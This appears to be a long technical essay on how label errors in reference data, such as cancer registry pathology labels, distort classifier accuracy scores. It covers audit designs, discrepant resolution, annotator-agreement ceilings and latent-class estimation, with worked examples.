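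### Checking labels that are already filled in

In a check that takes less work, the second person sees the report with the first person's labels beside it and corrects whatever looks wrong. At least as many labels are wrong as there are justified corrections, and the checker may overlook others. Kappa isn't meaningful here because the second person didn't label the report independently.

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of research methods, describes a study in which Buscemi and colleagues extracted data from 30 clinical trials twice, once with two independent reviewers and once with one reviewer and a checker. The error rate was 21.7 percentage points lower with two independent reviewers, who took 49 minutes longer on average. The reference data used to count errors were imperfect, because they were also one reviewer's work,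 checked by a statistician. The choice of design made little difference to the pooled results of the trials.

Part of the problem may be that people tend to go along with an answer they can see. The best evidence comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each mammogram. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and at others the software hides it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson et al., 2021) compared the two arrangements in 1.1 million women. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her for further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader did in about 2.3% of cases either way.

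Among all women the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases when blinded to the first decision and 33.0% when not. The disagreement rate was thus about one-seventh lower when the first decision was visible. Some of this difference may have other causes, because centres were not randomly assigned to blinded or unblinded reading. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which the blinding cannot explain.

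Someone who checks a label against a text can look for the words that support it, so seeing the label may influence them less than it would influence someone judging a faint shadow on a mammogram. The pattern is still worrying for cancer registries, because seeing the first decision made second readers more likely to accept a positive one, and a registry that applies positive labels generously to avoid missing cases will have most of its errors among those labels.

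### A blinded audit of a random sample

To estimate the share of wrong labels, a team can draw reports at random and have new readers label them without seeing the stored labels. An adjudicator settles any differences between the readers, and the team compares the result with the stored labels. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates the rate for the whole set. The amount of work depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the set. Sampling each label value separately also helps, because otherwise few errors among rare values would appear in the sample.

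Registries use a similar method to look for missed cases. According to SEER's *Casefinding Audits and Process Improvement*, auditors independently search for tumours in a random sample of facilities and time periods, match what they find against the registry's files, and follow up the unmatched cases. This gives the percentage of reportable cases that the registry missed, but does not count reports that staff marked as reportable by mistake.

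Auditors make errors too, and a team can measure how many by mixing in items whose correct labels it already knows. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image labels, did this with a single blinded annotator. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The study then corrected its estimates with the formula

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

Here p_obs is the share of labels that the annotator called wrong, f_w is the share of correct labels that the annotator rejects, and f_c is the share of wrong labels that the annotator accepts. With f_w at 0 and f_c at 0.29, the correction raises an observed error rate of 20% to 28%. This is a rough estimate because the 29% comes from only 14 mislabeled images, but an audit of pathology labels could include a few dozen known errors to estimate f_c with little extra work.

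### Reading only the disagreements

In the design that takes the least reviewing work, the reviewer reads only the reports for which the system's answer differs from the label, and decides which is right. Reviewers can usually see both answers. If they also know which answer came from the system, their opinion of the system may affect their verdict.

Reviewing disagreements is a good way to learn why a system and its labels differ. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, a study of a hospital cancer registry in Thailand, includes a review of 100 disagreements. In 45, the hospital did not hold the report with the patient's original diagnosis. Another 41 were false alarms, mostly on benign reports that used cancer-related terms or gave an equivocal impression. Nine were true misses by the software, and five were cancers that the registrars had missed.

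Checking only the reports on which the system and the label disagree is a poor way to estimate accuracy, because nobody looks at the reports on which they agree. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, says in its statistical guidance that it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even if they are always resolved correctly. In its invented example of 220 patients, the new test and the comparison method agree on 211 and are both wrong on seven of those. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also notes that methodologists typically advise against the practice because its estimates are biased.

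The remedy is to check some of the agreeing cases as well. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* used a language model to flag doubtful entries in a database of cancer gene variants, then reviewed random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged entries.

### The Kentucky audit

An audit at the Kentucky Cancer Registry shows how much a review of disagreements can miss. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a classifier to decide whether a pathology report is reportable, meaning it contains a finding the registry must record. The training labels came from the registry's routine work, in which a single specialist sorted each incoming report quickly and tried above all not to miss a cancer case. The researchers relabeled the specialist's categories "Needs Review", "History of Cancer", "Recurrence" and "Metastases"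 as reportable, and "No Cancer" and a few project-specific categories as non-reportable.

The researchers tested the classifier on 418,166 other reports, 154,580 labeled reportable and 263,586 labeled non-reportable. About half of these reports had not been read by a person. An older classifier, trained on reports from Seattle, had rejected them, and the researchers treated its rejection as a non-reportable label.

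The audit covered 300 reports drawn at random from each label. Two specialists who had not assigned the original labels independently read all 600 in full. They applied the 2024 national coding rules to the text of each report and ignored any other information the registry might have about the patient. A third specialist settled their disagreements. The auditors overturned 62 of the 300 reportable labels (20.7%) and one of the 300 non-reportable labels (0.3%). The overturned non-reportable label belonged to a report in the "No Cancer" category that contained the words "New diagnosis CML" (chronic myeloid leukaemia). Only two of the three auditors counted that report as reportable.

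A specialist who keeps a report when in doubt would probably make errors this lopsided. But some of the 62 may not be the specialist's mistakes. The sample contained six "History of Cancer" reports labeled reportable, and the auditors overturned all six, which suggests that the coding rules and the researchers' conversion treated past cancers differently. The other 56 came from the 293 reports in the "Needs Review" category, and a specialist who asks for another look at a report has not necessarily judged it reportable. The sorting may have been fine for the registry's purposes, and the label became wrong only when the researchers used it as a final answer.

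Routine data from other settings can be cleaner. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiation oncology notes, manual review contradicted about 7.5% of the routine reference values.

The two Kentucky auditors also disagreed with each other. One found 247 reportable reports and the other 219, and the final count was 239. They must have disagreed on at least 28 of the 600 reports, and their kappa was at most 0.90. The first auditor's labels alone would have reduced the original 300 reportable reports by 53, and the second's by 81.

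The classifier agreed with the routine labels on 61 of the 62 reports wrongly labelled reportable. This is unsurprising, since it had learned from 1.4 million reports labelled by the same routine process, and its developers had tuned it to avoid misses. It contradicted the wrong "No Cancer" label on the leukaemia report. Anyone who reviewed only the disagreements in this sample would have found two of the 63 wrong labels.

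Hands and colleagues also reviewed some disagreements from the full test set. They read 30 of the 478 reportable reports that the classifier had apparently missed. They found nothing reportable in 26 of them, many of which explicitly ruled out cancer. The other four were real misses, all involving rare conditions. They also read 30 of the 25,448 apparent false alarms, nine of which contained reportable findings. Four of these nine were obvious cancers, with wording such as "Ovary positive for malignancy".

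### What the audit does to the classifier's scores

The published scores treat every label as correct. The classifier flagged 179,550 reports, 154,102 of which had the label reportable, for a precision of 0.858. Its miss rate was 478 out of 154,580, or 0.3%. The audit makes a rough correction possible, on four assumptions:

- The auditors' final answers are right.
- The 300 reports from each label are typical of all reports with that label.
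- The 30 apparent misses that the researchers read are typical of all 478.
- No reportable report escaped both the label and the classifier.

In the audit, 61 of 300 reportable labels were wrong and the classifier made the same error. At that rate, about 31,400 of the apparent correct hits in the test set would be false positives. One in 300 non-reportable labels was wrong and the classifier had correctly flagged the report, which would add about 900 hits. Of the 478 apparent misses, about 64 (4 in 30) would be real.

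| | According to the labels | Rough estimate after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable reports in the test set | 154,580 | 123,600 |
| Reports that the classifier flagged | 179,550 | 179,550 |
| Flagged reports that are reportable | 154,102 | 123,550 |
| Precision | 0.858 | 0.69 |
| Reportable reports that the classifier missed | 478 | 64 |
| Miss rate | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The same audit therefore lowers both the classifier's measured precision and its number of misses, because the labels mark too many reports as reportable. When the classifier agreed with one of these wrong labels, its false alarm was scored as a hit, and when it correctly rejected the report, that was scored as a miss.

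The estimate for precision is fairly reliable. It would be about 0.73 if three in ten of the apparent false alarms were really reportable, as in the researchers' sample of 30. That share is probably too high for the whole test set, because it would mean that about 2.9% of all non-reportable labels were wrong, while the auditors found one error in 300. The researchers took ten reports from each of three subsets, but one subset, reports that the registry had linked to a known cancer case, contained only about 8% of all false alarms. Either way, precision is nearer 0.7 than 0.858. Registry staff would read about 56,000 flagged reports that were not reportable, rather than the 25,448 that the labels imply.

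The miss rate estimate is less certain because it depends heavily on the fourth assumption. About 238,000 reports were non-reportable according to both the label and the classifier. Roughly 270 of these would have been in the audit, and the auditors found nothing reportable among them. But if one in 750 of the 238,000 were reportable, the real miss rate would be back at 0.3%. The real rate is probably well below that, since the classifier flags doubtful reports so readily. However, the Seattle classifier that supplied most of the non-reportable labels has the same basic design, so both could easily miss the same rare cancers.

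After the audit, Hands and colleagues estimated that 39.8% of reports were reportable, but this figure applies to a sample designed so that half the reports were labeled reportable. In the full test set, only 37% of reports had that label, and the corrected share is about 30%.

### How many reports to re-read

The 62 overturned labels in the random sample of 300 give an error rate of 20.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.5% to 25.6%. For the whole test set, this means roughly 25,000 to 40,000 wrong reportable labels, and a precision between 0.64 and 0.72 if nearly all the non-reportable labels are right. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many reports.

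Hands and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a fall in the reportable share. With 600 reports, they had an 84% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 44%. That is enough to show that the labels have a problem, but the size of the problem remains quite uncertain.

The interval also accounts only for random variation in which reports were sampled. It corresponds to between 49 and 77 overturned labels in a sample of 300, while the two auditors' separate counts imply net drops of 53 and 81. The choice of auditor thus mattered about as much as the choice of reports, and a larger sample would not have reduced the difference between auditors.

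Small samples are most misleading when the checker finds no errors at all. If 3% of labels are wrong, the chance that 100 random labels are all correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A clean check of 100 labels is therefore just about compatible with an error rate of 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after n clean checks is 3/n:

| Labels checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
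|---|---|
| 33 | 9% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

By the same rule, the registry would need to re-read about 2,200 reports that were both labeled and classified as non-reportable, and find no errors, to show that the real miss rate is below 0.3%. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report each result as both a fraction and a percentage, with its 95% confidence interval. Reporting label audits this way would let readers distinguish a check that found no errors in 30 reports from one that found none in 1,000.

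These calculations apply to one field at a time. Re-reading 100 reports with 25 fields each checks 2,500 labels, but these checks are not independent, because errors tend to cluster in particular reports and fields. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate cancer scans, calls for separate results for each variable, because values that a report states outright are much more reliable than those the reader has to infer. Many reports do not mention some fields, such as HER2, so a random sample of 100 reports may contain only a couple of dozen results to check for such a field.

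## How wrong labels change the accuracy score

A wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error and an answer with the same mistake count as correct. Measured accuracy can therefore be lower or higher than true accuracy, depending on how often the system repeats the errors in the labels.

### If the errors are independent

Suppose that the system's errors have nothing to do with the annotator's. Let *a* be the system's true accuracy, *b* the share of labels that are right, and *s* the chance that system and label coincide when both are wrong. A match can happen in two ways. Either both are right, with probability *ab*, or both are wrong in the same way, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*s*. So:

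measured accuracy = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*s*

A yes/no field has only one wrong answer, so when the system and the label are both wrong, they agree, and the answer is scored as correct. If the system is right 98% of the time and the labels 95% of the time, measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932. A perfect system would score 0.95 against the same labels. In a field with four values, a wrong system answer and a wrong label would match about 1/3 of the time if wrong answers are spread evenly, but this hardly changes the result (0.931), because the system and the label are rarely both wrong.

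| True accuracy | Measured, 95% of labels right | Measured, 99% of labels right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Swapping *a* and *b* in the formula doesn't change the result, so a score of 94.1% could result mainly from system errors or mainly from label errors.

Independent label errors lower every score and make improvements look smaller, but they don't change how systems rank, apart from sampling noise. When 95% of labels are right, halving a system's error rate from 2% to 1% reduces its mismatches with the labels only from 6.8% to 5.9%, or by about an eighth. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a similar effect for measurements mined from scientific papers. Cleaning the training data reduced a model's average error by 22%, but the measured reduction was only 16%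 when the test records still contained errors.

Wrong labels lower exact-match accuracy much more than accuracy on individual labels. If each of a report's 25 labels has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 25 are right in only 28% of reports (0.95²⁵), so a perfect system would score 28%. With a 99% chance for each label, it would score 78%.

An evaluator who has estimated *b* from an audit can solve the formula for *a*. For a yes/no field with measured accuracy *m*:

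*a* = (*m* + *b* − 1) / (2*b* − 1)

With *m* = 0.932 and *b* = 0.95, this gives the correct value, 0.98. If the audit's estimate of *b* had been 0.94 or 0.96, the answer would have been 0.991 or 0.970, so uncertainty in the audit makes the corrected accuracy uncertain too. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven similar methods for medical tests whose reference has known error rates. The formula above also fails if the errors are not independent, which is often the case in practice.

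### Two systems and the same wrong labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no fields, 50 have wrong labels. Two systems each make 10 errors on the correctly labelled fields. System A also matches 30 of the wrong labels, while System B matches none.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, system right | 940 | 940 |
| Label right, system wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Label wrong, system repeats it | 30 | 0 |
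| Label wrong, system right | 20 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 99.0% |

System B makes a quarter as many errors as System A but scores three points lower, because System A repeats 30 of the 50 wrong labels. System A is right 96% of the time, so if its errors were independent of the label errors, it would repeat only about two of the wrong labels by coincidence.

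On a yes/no field, a system that repeats a wrong label is marked correct, and one that doesn't is marked wrong even though its answer is right. Measured accuracy therefore exceeds true accuracy by the number of wrong labels the system repeats minus the number it doesn't, divided by the total number of fields. System A repeats 30 of 50 wrong labels in 1,000 fields, so its score is (30 − 20)/1,000, or one percentage point, too high. System B repeats none of 50, so its difference is (0 − 50)/1,000, and its score is five points too low. A system's score is too high whenever it repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

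A score above the accuracy of the labels is a warning sign. System A scores 97.0% on labels that are 95.0% right, which is possible only if it repeats at least 20 wrong labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a telephone speaker has finished, puts the accuracy of its test labels at 97.1% and says that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored 86.1%, so label quality was not yet limiting the score.

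### Which label errors a system repeats

A system is most likely to share errors with its test labels if it was trained on labels made in the same way. The Kentucky classifier was trained on such labels, and it repeated 61 of 62 wrong labels. If a registry's staff habitually record "suspicious" nodes as positive, a system trained on their entries will do the same, and the test will count those errors as correct answers.

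If a classifier learns to repeat labelling errors that also occur in the test set, those errors are hard to detect from its mismatches because they are scored as correct. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the training and test labels for a small classifier came from the same generator. An unrelated model disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels, and such disagreements explained only 11% of the classifier's apparent mistakes. That suggests most of the mistakes were real, but the 11% does not include any wrong labels the classifier had learned to repeat.

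Errors can also coincide without shared training. An ambiguous phrase may mislead a person and a program in the same way. Both may also take the same shortcut, such as reading the main diagnosis and missing a HER2 result in the addendum. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one benchmark, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

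Finally, a model may have seen the test labels during training. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged benchmark questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, a sign that the label may be wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. A model that agrees with the flagged labels may have memorised the benchmark or been tuned too closely to it. Models could also memorise public collections of pathology reports or be tuned too closely to them.

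A system is unlikely to repeat a typing slip, a value entered in the wrong patient's record or a label based on a mammogram it never received, so these errors mostly lower its score. For a prompted model tested on labels that people wrote by hand, they probably outnumber the errors that the model repeats. Mallick and Roy, for instance, used no model output to build or correct their reference database, so any errors the database shares with their models must have another cause, such as ambiguous wording.

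### Correcting labels only where the system disagrees

Evaluators who suspect label errors often review the mismatches, correct any wrong labels and recalculate the score. For System A, a careful reviewer would read 30 mismatches and find 20 wrong labels and 10 system errors. Correcting the 20 labels gives 990 matches out of 1,000, a score of 99.0%. True accuracy is still 96.0%, because the review misses the 30 fields where System A made the same error as the label, which count as matches.

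For System B, the reviewer would read 60 mismatches, correct 50 labels and also arrive at 99.0%, which is correct for this system. The review has turned a wrong ranking into a tie. Even with a perfect reviewer, the corrected score leaves out errors that match the original labels, so it is an upper limit on true accuracy.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis, and statisticians have criticised it for decades. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) discussed its use with DNA tests for chlamydia, where the reference was known to be imperfect. In the FDA's invented example of 220 patients, the new test agreed with the comparison method in 95.9% of cases. Resolving the disagreements raised this figure to 99.5%, although the new test was right for only 212 patients (96.4%).

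The agency also notes that settling disputed labels by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement, because resolution can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. For System A, coin flips would overturn about 15 of the 30 disputed labels and raise the score to roughly 98.5%.

The practice continues despite the criticism. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 discrepant results and reported that positive agreement had improved to 95.3%, with 34 of the discrepancies still unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the better approach of investigating the discrepancies and publishing the findings without using them to recalculate the test's performance.

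The same issue will arise for Mallick and Roy, who have a pathologist reviewing the answers where the models and the database differ. Their best model differs from the database on about 390 of 27,825 values. Any accuracy score recalculated from that review alone will again be an upper bound.

Reviewing a sample of the matches would fix this. System A has 970 matches, of which 30 are wrong. If a reviewer read a random 200 of them and found six errors, the estimated error rate among matches would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. Combined with the review of mismatches, the estimate of true accuracy would be about 96%, with a range of 93% to 98%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 99.0% estimated from reviewing only the mismatches.

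### Is annotator agreement a ceiling?

Many researchers treat the agreement between two annotators as the highest score a system can reach, so if the annotators agree on only 94% of fields, they expect no program to score above 94%.

A system's measured accuracy can be higher than the agreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators make independent errors on a yes/no field and each is right with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If this is 0.94, *p* is about 0.97. A perfect system would then match either annotator about 97% of the time, three points more often than they match each other. Any system more accurate than the annotators would also score above 94%.

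A system can score even further above the agreement between annotators when it is tested against resolved labels. If three annotators are each right 97% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 99.7% of the time (0.97³ + 3 × 0.97² × 0.03), so a perfect system would score 99.7%. Any two of the annotators would still agree 94% of the time.

This calculation also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose instead that both annotators follow the same mistaken rule in 5% of fields and make independent errors in the rest. If they still agree on 94% of fields overall, each is right in only about 92%, so a perfect system would match each annotator less often than they match each other. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine how high a correct system can score.

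In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that systems cannot score higher than annotator agreement. Neither they nor a professional literature search service found a source that established it. They found six papers reporting 20 systems that had scored above annotator agreement, with a median score of 0.84 against a median agreement of 0.75. Some of these systems came from a competition to extract timelines from Mayo Clinic notes and pathology reports. A few of those also scored above the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels, which is a fairer comparison.

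The counterexamples show that annotator agreement is not a strict ceiling on system scores, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. The search was for systems that had scored above agreement, so it doesn't show how common they are. The comparison usually sets a system's F1 against an agreement figure that may be on a different scale. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the excess is not noise, because scores and agreement were strongly correlated across the 20 systems (0.81). But selecting only pairs in which the score exceeds agreement produces some correlation by itself. The correlation fell to 0.51 when they added the systems that had not scored above agreement.

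Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, also disputed the persistent claim that a model cannot score higher than annotators score against each other. They tested it with simulations in which two annotators gave yes/no labels at random, with a yes becoming more likely as a single measured variable increased. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who reached 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it always gave the more probable answer, while the annotators' labels varied on borderline items.

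They then varied how consistent the annotators were, how much they differed in strictness, whether the model's answers were noisy and how much the annotators relied on a variable that the model could not see. The model beat annotator agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. It lost mainly when the annotators relied most on the hidden variable, a situation like that of a registrar who has the whole patient file while the software has one report. Larger differences between the annotators helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

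The simulations contain no correct answer separate from the annotators' labels, so that last result shows only that a model can agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other, not that it is right more often. If both annotators had made the same systematic mistake, the model would have learned it.

Later work mostly rejects the claim that human agreement sets an upper bound on model performance. *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers*, which cites both papers, calls the claim a heuristic that researchers state without proof. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, says that the bound can no longer be assumed, but warns that models may be consistent and still biased.

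In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model graded 168 images. Weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of people, while the model reached 0.73 against the majority verdict. These figures are not directly comparable because the majority verdict of four people is more stable than one person's. The model's kappa against individual people was 0.53 to 0.58, only slightly above the human average.

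The choice of target matters even more in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), where 80 raters scored people speaking a second language. The average correlation between two raters was only 0.39, but an individual rater's correlation with the consensus was about 0.6. The estimated limit for a system scored against that consensus was 0.99, so a system could be far above pairwise agreement and still be well below that limit.

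Resnik and Lin, in a statement collected by Boguslav and Cohen, make the more modest claim that agreement sets "the upper limit on our ability to *measure* automated performance" (emphasis added). *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues similarly that a classifier that outscores a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling from half of the annotators and scores the system against the other half. It treats any score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that either the estimate was too low or test labels had leaked.

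This more modest claim seems partly right. A score above annotator agreement could mean that the system is more accurate than the annotators, or that it has learned their mistakes, as System A did, and we can't tell which from the score. But a score at or below annotator agreement is no more trustworthy, so agreement is a poor threshold for deciding which scores to trust.

### Estimating label accuracy without trusted labels

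If several annotators have labelled the same reports, statisticians can estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. The standard method is a latent-class model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each field has one unobserved true value, and that each annotator has a fixed probability of recording each value given the true one. *AGORA* (2026) notes that a field with K possible values requires K(K − 1) probabilities per annotator, or 12 if there are four values.

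The calculation starts from a guess at the true values, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess, then recalculates the probable true values, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates. These two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

In a simplified case, annotators' accuracies can be calculated from how often they agree with each other. Suppose annotators X, Y and Z label a yes/no field and make independent errors, and each annotator's accuracy is the same whether the correct answer is yes or no. For any two of them, 2 × agreement − 1 equals (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1). The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If X and Y agree on 94.2% of fields, X and Z on 90.3%, and Y and Z on 88.6%, then X is right 98% of the time, Y 96% and Z 92%.

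The full model for a yes/no field has five unknowns: how common the finding is, and each annotator's false-positive and false-negative rates. Two annotators are not enough to estimate all five, because the four counts in their two-by-two table supply only three independent figures. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which had only two model classifiers, used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

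The method also assumes independent errors, and its results can be badly wrong when errors are shared. Suppose X is a registrar, and Y and Z are two systems trained on the same labels. The systems agree with each other on 990 of 1,000 fields, and each agrees with the registrar on 940. The equations then give an accuracy of 99.5% for the systems and 94.4% for the registrar. But the counts would be the same if the systems shared 50 errors and made five more each, while the registrar made five errors elsewhere. The registrar's accuracy would then be 99.5% and the systems' 94.5%.

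Assuming that annotators make errors independently is a serious problem when the annotators are language models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that models share too much training data for their errors to be independent, and gives a range instead of a single estimate. In an example with three model judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that wrongly assuming independence can reverse the chosen label even when each judge's error rates are known exactly.

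The assumption of one true value per field is also doubtful, at least for ambiguous reports. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the method counts legitimate disagreement as incompetence. An annotator who reasonably records "suspicious" while the others record "positive" would get a higher error rate. The FDA also cautions that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates, and it recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions. Latent-class estimates are probably more useful for deciding which annotators or fields to audit first than for replacing the audit.

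### When systems are as accurate as their labels

A few wrong labels hardly mattered when systems made errors in a fifth of fields, but they matter much more now that systems make far fewer errors. The best model in Mallick and Roy's study, for example, matches 98.6% of field values.

Each wrong label can move the score by at most one field in either direction, so true accuracy lies within *L* points of measured accuracy, where *L* is the percentage of labels that are wrong. Two systems are therefore certain to be in the right order only if their scores differ by more than 2*L*. Mallick and Roy's smaller generative model scored 91.8%, 6.8 points below the best model, so the best model is certain to be more accurate on these reports if fewer than 3.4% of the labels are wrong. For a model that scored 98.0%, the same certainty would require fewer than 0.3% of the labels to be wrong. Very few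 sets of pathology labels are likely to be that accurate, and confirming that one is would require re-reading at least 1,000 values and finding no errors.

Real rankings often change less than in this worst case. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, adding the missing correct answers raised the best image classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its apparent errors had been on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct. But on the part of the test that people had corrected, none of the top ten models moved more than two places in the ranking.

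Rankings changed far more in a test of systems that turn questions into database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) corrected 100 examples from a benchmark and re-ran 16 systems. Roughly half of a related sample from the benchmark had errors. After the corrections, some systems moved by as many as nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. Labels with this many errors are clearly no basis for choosing between systems, although some of the movement may be due to chance because the test used only 100 examples.

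Label errors can remain in a test even after careful correction. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied choosing a word's meaning in context. Three lexicographers reviewed doubtful labels, which led to 211 changes and 56 deletions. On the corrected test, the leading models scored close to 95%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. A panel of models had selected the labels for review, so wrong labels that the panel agreed with may remain.

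Evaluators who only need to choose between two systems can avoid much of this work by re-reading only the fields on which the systems differ, regardless of their labels. Fields on which both give the same answer, right or wrong, cannot affect which is better. If Systems A and B make their own errors on different fields, they differ on 50 of the 1,000. A careful reader would find System B right on 40 of these and System A on 10, so 50 readings would give the true difference of three points. They would not give either system's accuracy, because the reader would not check the fields on which both make the same error.

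## Sorting annotation errors from model failures

A mismatch shows only that the system and the label have different values. To find out which is wrong, someone has to open the pathology report and look for the words behind each value. The reviewer can then put the mismatch into one of four classes:

- **Annotation error:** the label is wrong, or the report does not support it.
- **Multi-label error:** the report has several correct values for the field, and the label or the system records only some of them or pairs them wrongly.
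- **Attribute-qualification error:** the finding is right but a qualifier, such as certainty or side, is wrong.
- **Model failure:** the report clearly supports the label, and the system's answer is wrong.

Published studies use similar categories but name them differently, and some of the names are confusing. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) sorts 103 mismatched sentences from radiology reports and calls a clear mistake in the manual labels an "incorrect correction".

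### Questions to ask about each mismatch

The reviewer needs the full report, the annotation guidelines and four questions:

1. Does the text support the label?
2. Does the text support the system's answer?
3. Does the field have more than one correct value?
4. Is the finding right and only its qualifier wrong?

Questions 1 and 2 need separate answers, because a wrong label does not make the system right. If the text supports only the system's answer, the mismatch is an annotation error. If the text supports neither value, both are wrong, and the reviewer should record both mistakes. If it supports both, the report probably has several correct values, although sometimes the guidelines allow two readings or the two values mean the same thing.

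If the text supports only the label, the reviewer still has to check whether the system paired values wrongly or got only a qualifier wrong. Any remaining mismatch is a model failure, in which the system omitted a value, invented one or misread the text.

The table applies these questions to the invented breast cancer report. The report describes a grade 2 invasive tumour with ductal carcinoma in situ, and a lymph node "suspicious" for cancer. It gives no tumour size or HER2 result.

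| Field | Label | System's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axillary node status | positive | suspicious | Annotation error |
| Tumour size | 18 mm, from a scan | not stated | Annotation error |
| Tumour size | 18 mm, from a scan | 22 mm | Annotation error, and the system invented a value |
| Histological type | invasive ductal carcinoma | ductal carcinoma in situ | Multi-label error |
| Axillary node status | suspicious | positive | Attribute-qualification error |
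| Grade | 2 | not stated | Model failure (omission) |
| HER2 | not stated | negative | Model failure (invention) |
| Grade | 2 | 3 | Model failure (misreading) |

Some of these verdicts depend on the guidelines. If the guidelines required annotators to record only the invasive tumour, "ductal carcinoma in situ" would be a model failure. The classes also overlap, since the annotator's mistake in the first row was a wrong qualifier.

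The simplest solution is to record the source of each error separately from its type. *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models* (Hein, Christie and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that reads kidney tumour reports. The paper records the source and severity of every mismatch, along with the situation that led to it, such as an unclear specimen name or a reference to the patient's medical history.

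### Slips

The clearest annotation errors are slips, in which the annotator overlooks a value or enters the wrong one. They are common in data that staff enter during routine work. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a language model filled in 61 items per patient from German notes on prostate cancer. Study nurses and physicians had already entered the same items in a research database. When a medical physicist checked their entries for the ten test patients, about 7.5% needed changing, and most corrections concerned two dates. The study's explanations for the errors include time pressure and notes that give a date several times or only in part.

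Many annotation errors are missing values. In the data used to develop the prompts, the database had no date for 24 patients' first ECOG score (a rating of how well a patient manages daily life), but the model returned one. The notes contained a date for 23 of these patients, so the missing value was nearly always an annotation error. However, only 14 of the model's dates were correct. For the other nine of those 23 patients, the label and the model were both wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the label would have counted the model's nine wrong dates as correct.

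When the model gives a value and the label is blank, the error can also be the model's. In the test set, which had checked labels, the model supplied values for 5.5% of items that the labels left blank or marked as unknown. The radiation oncology study attributes these mainly to confusion between clinical stage, which doctors estimate before surgery, and pathological stage, which depends on the removed tissue. The same kind of mismatch had different causes in the two datasets, and telling them apart required reading the notes.

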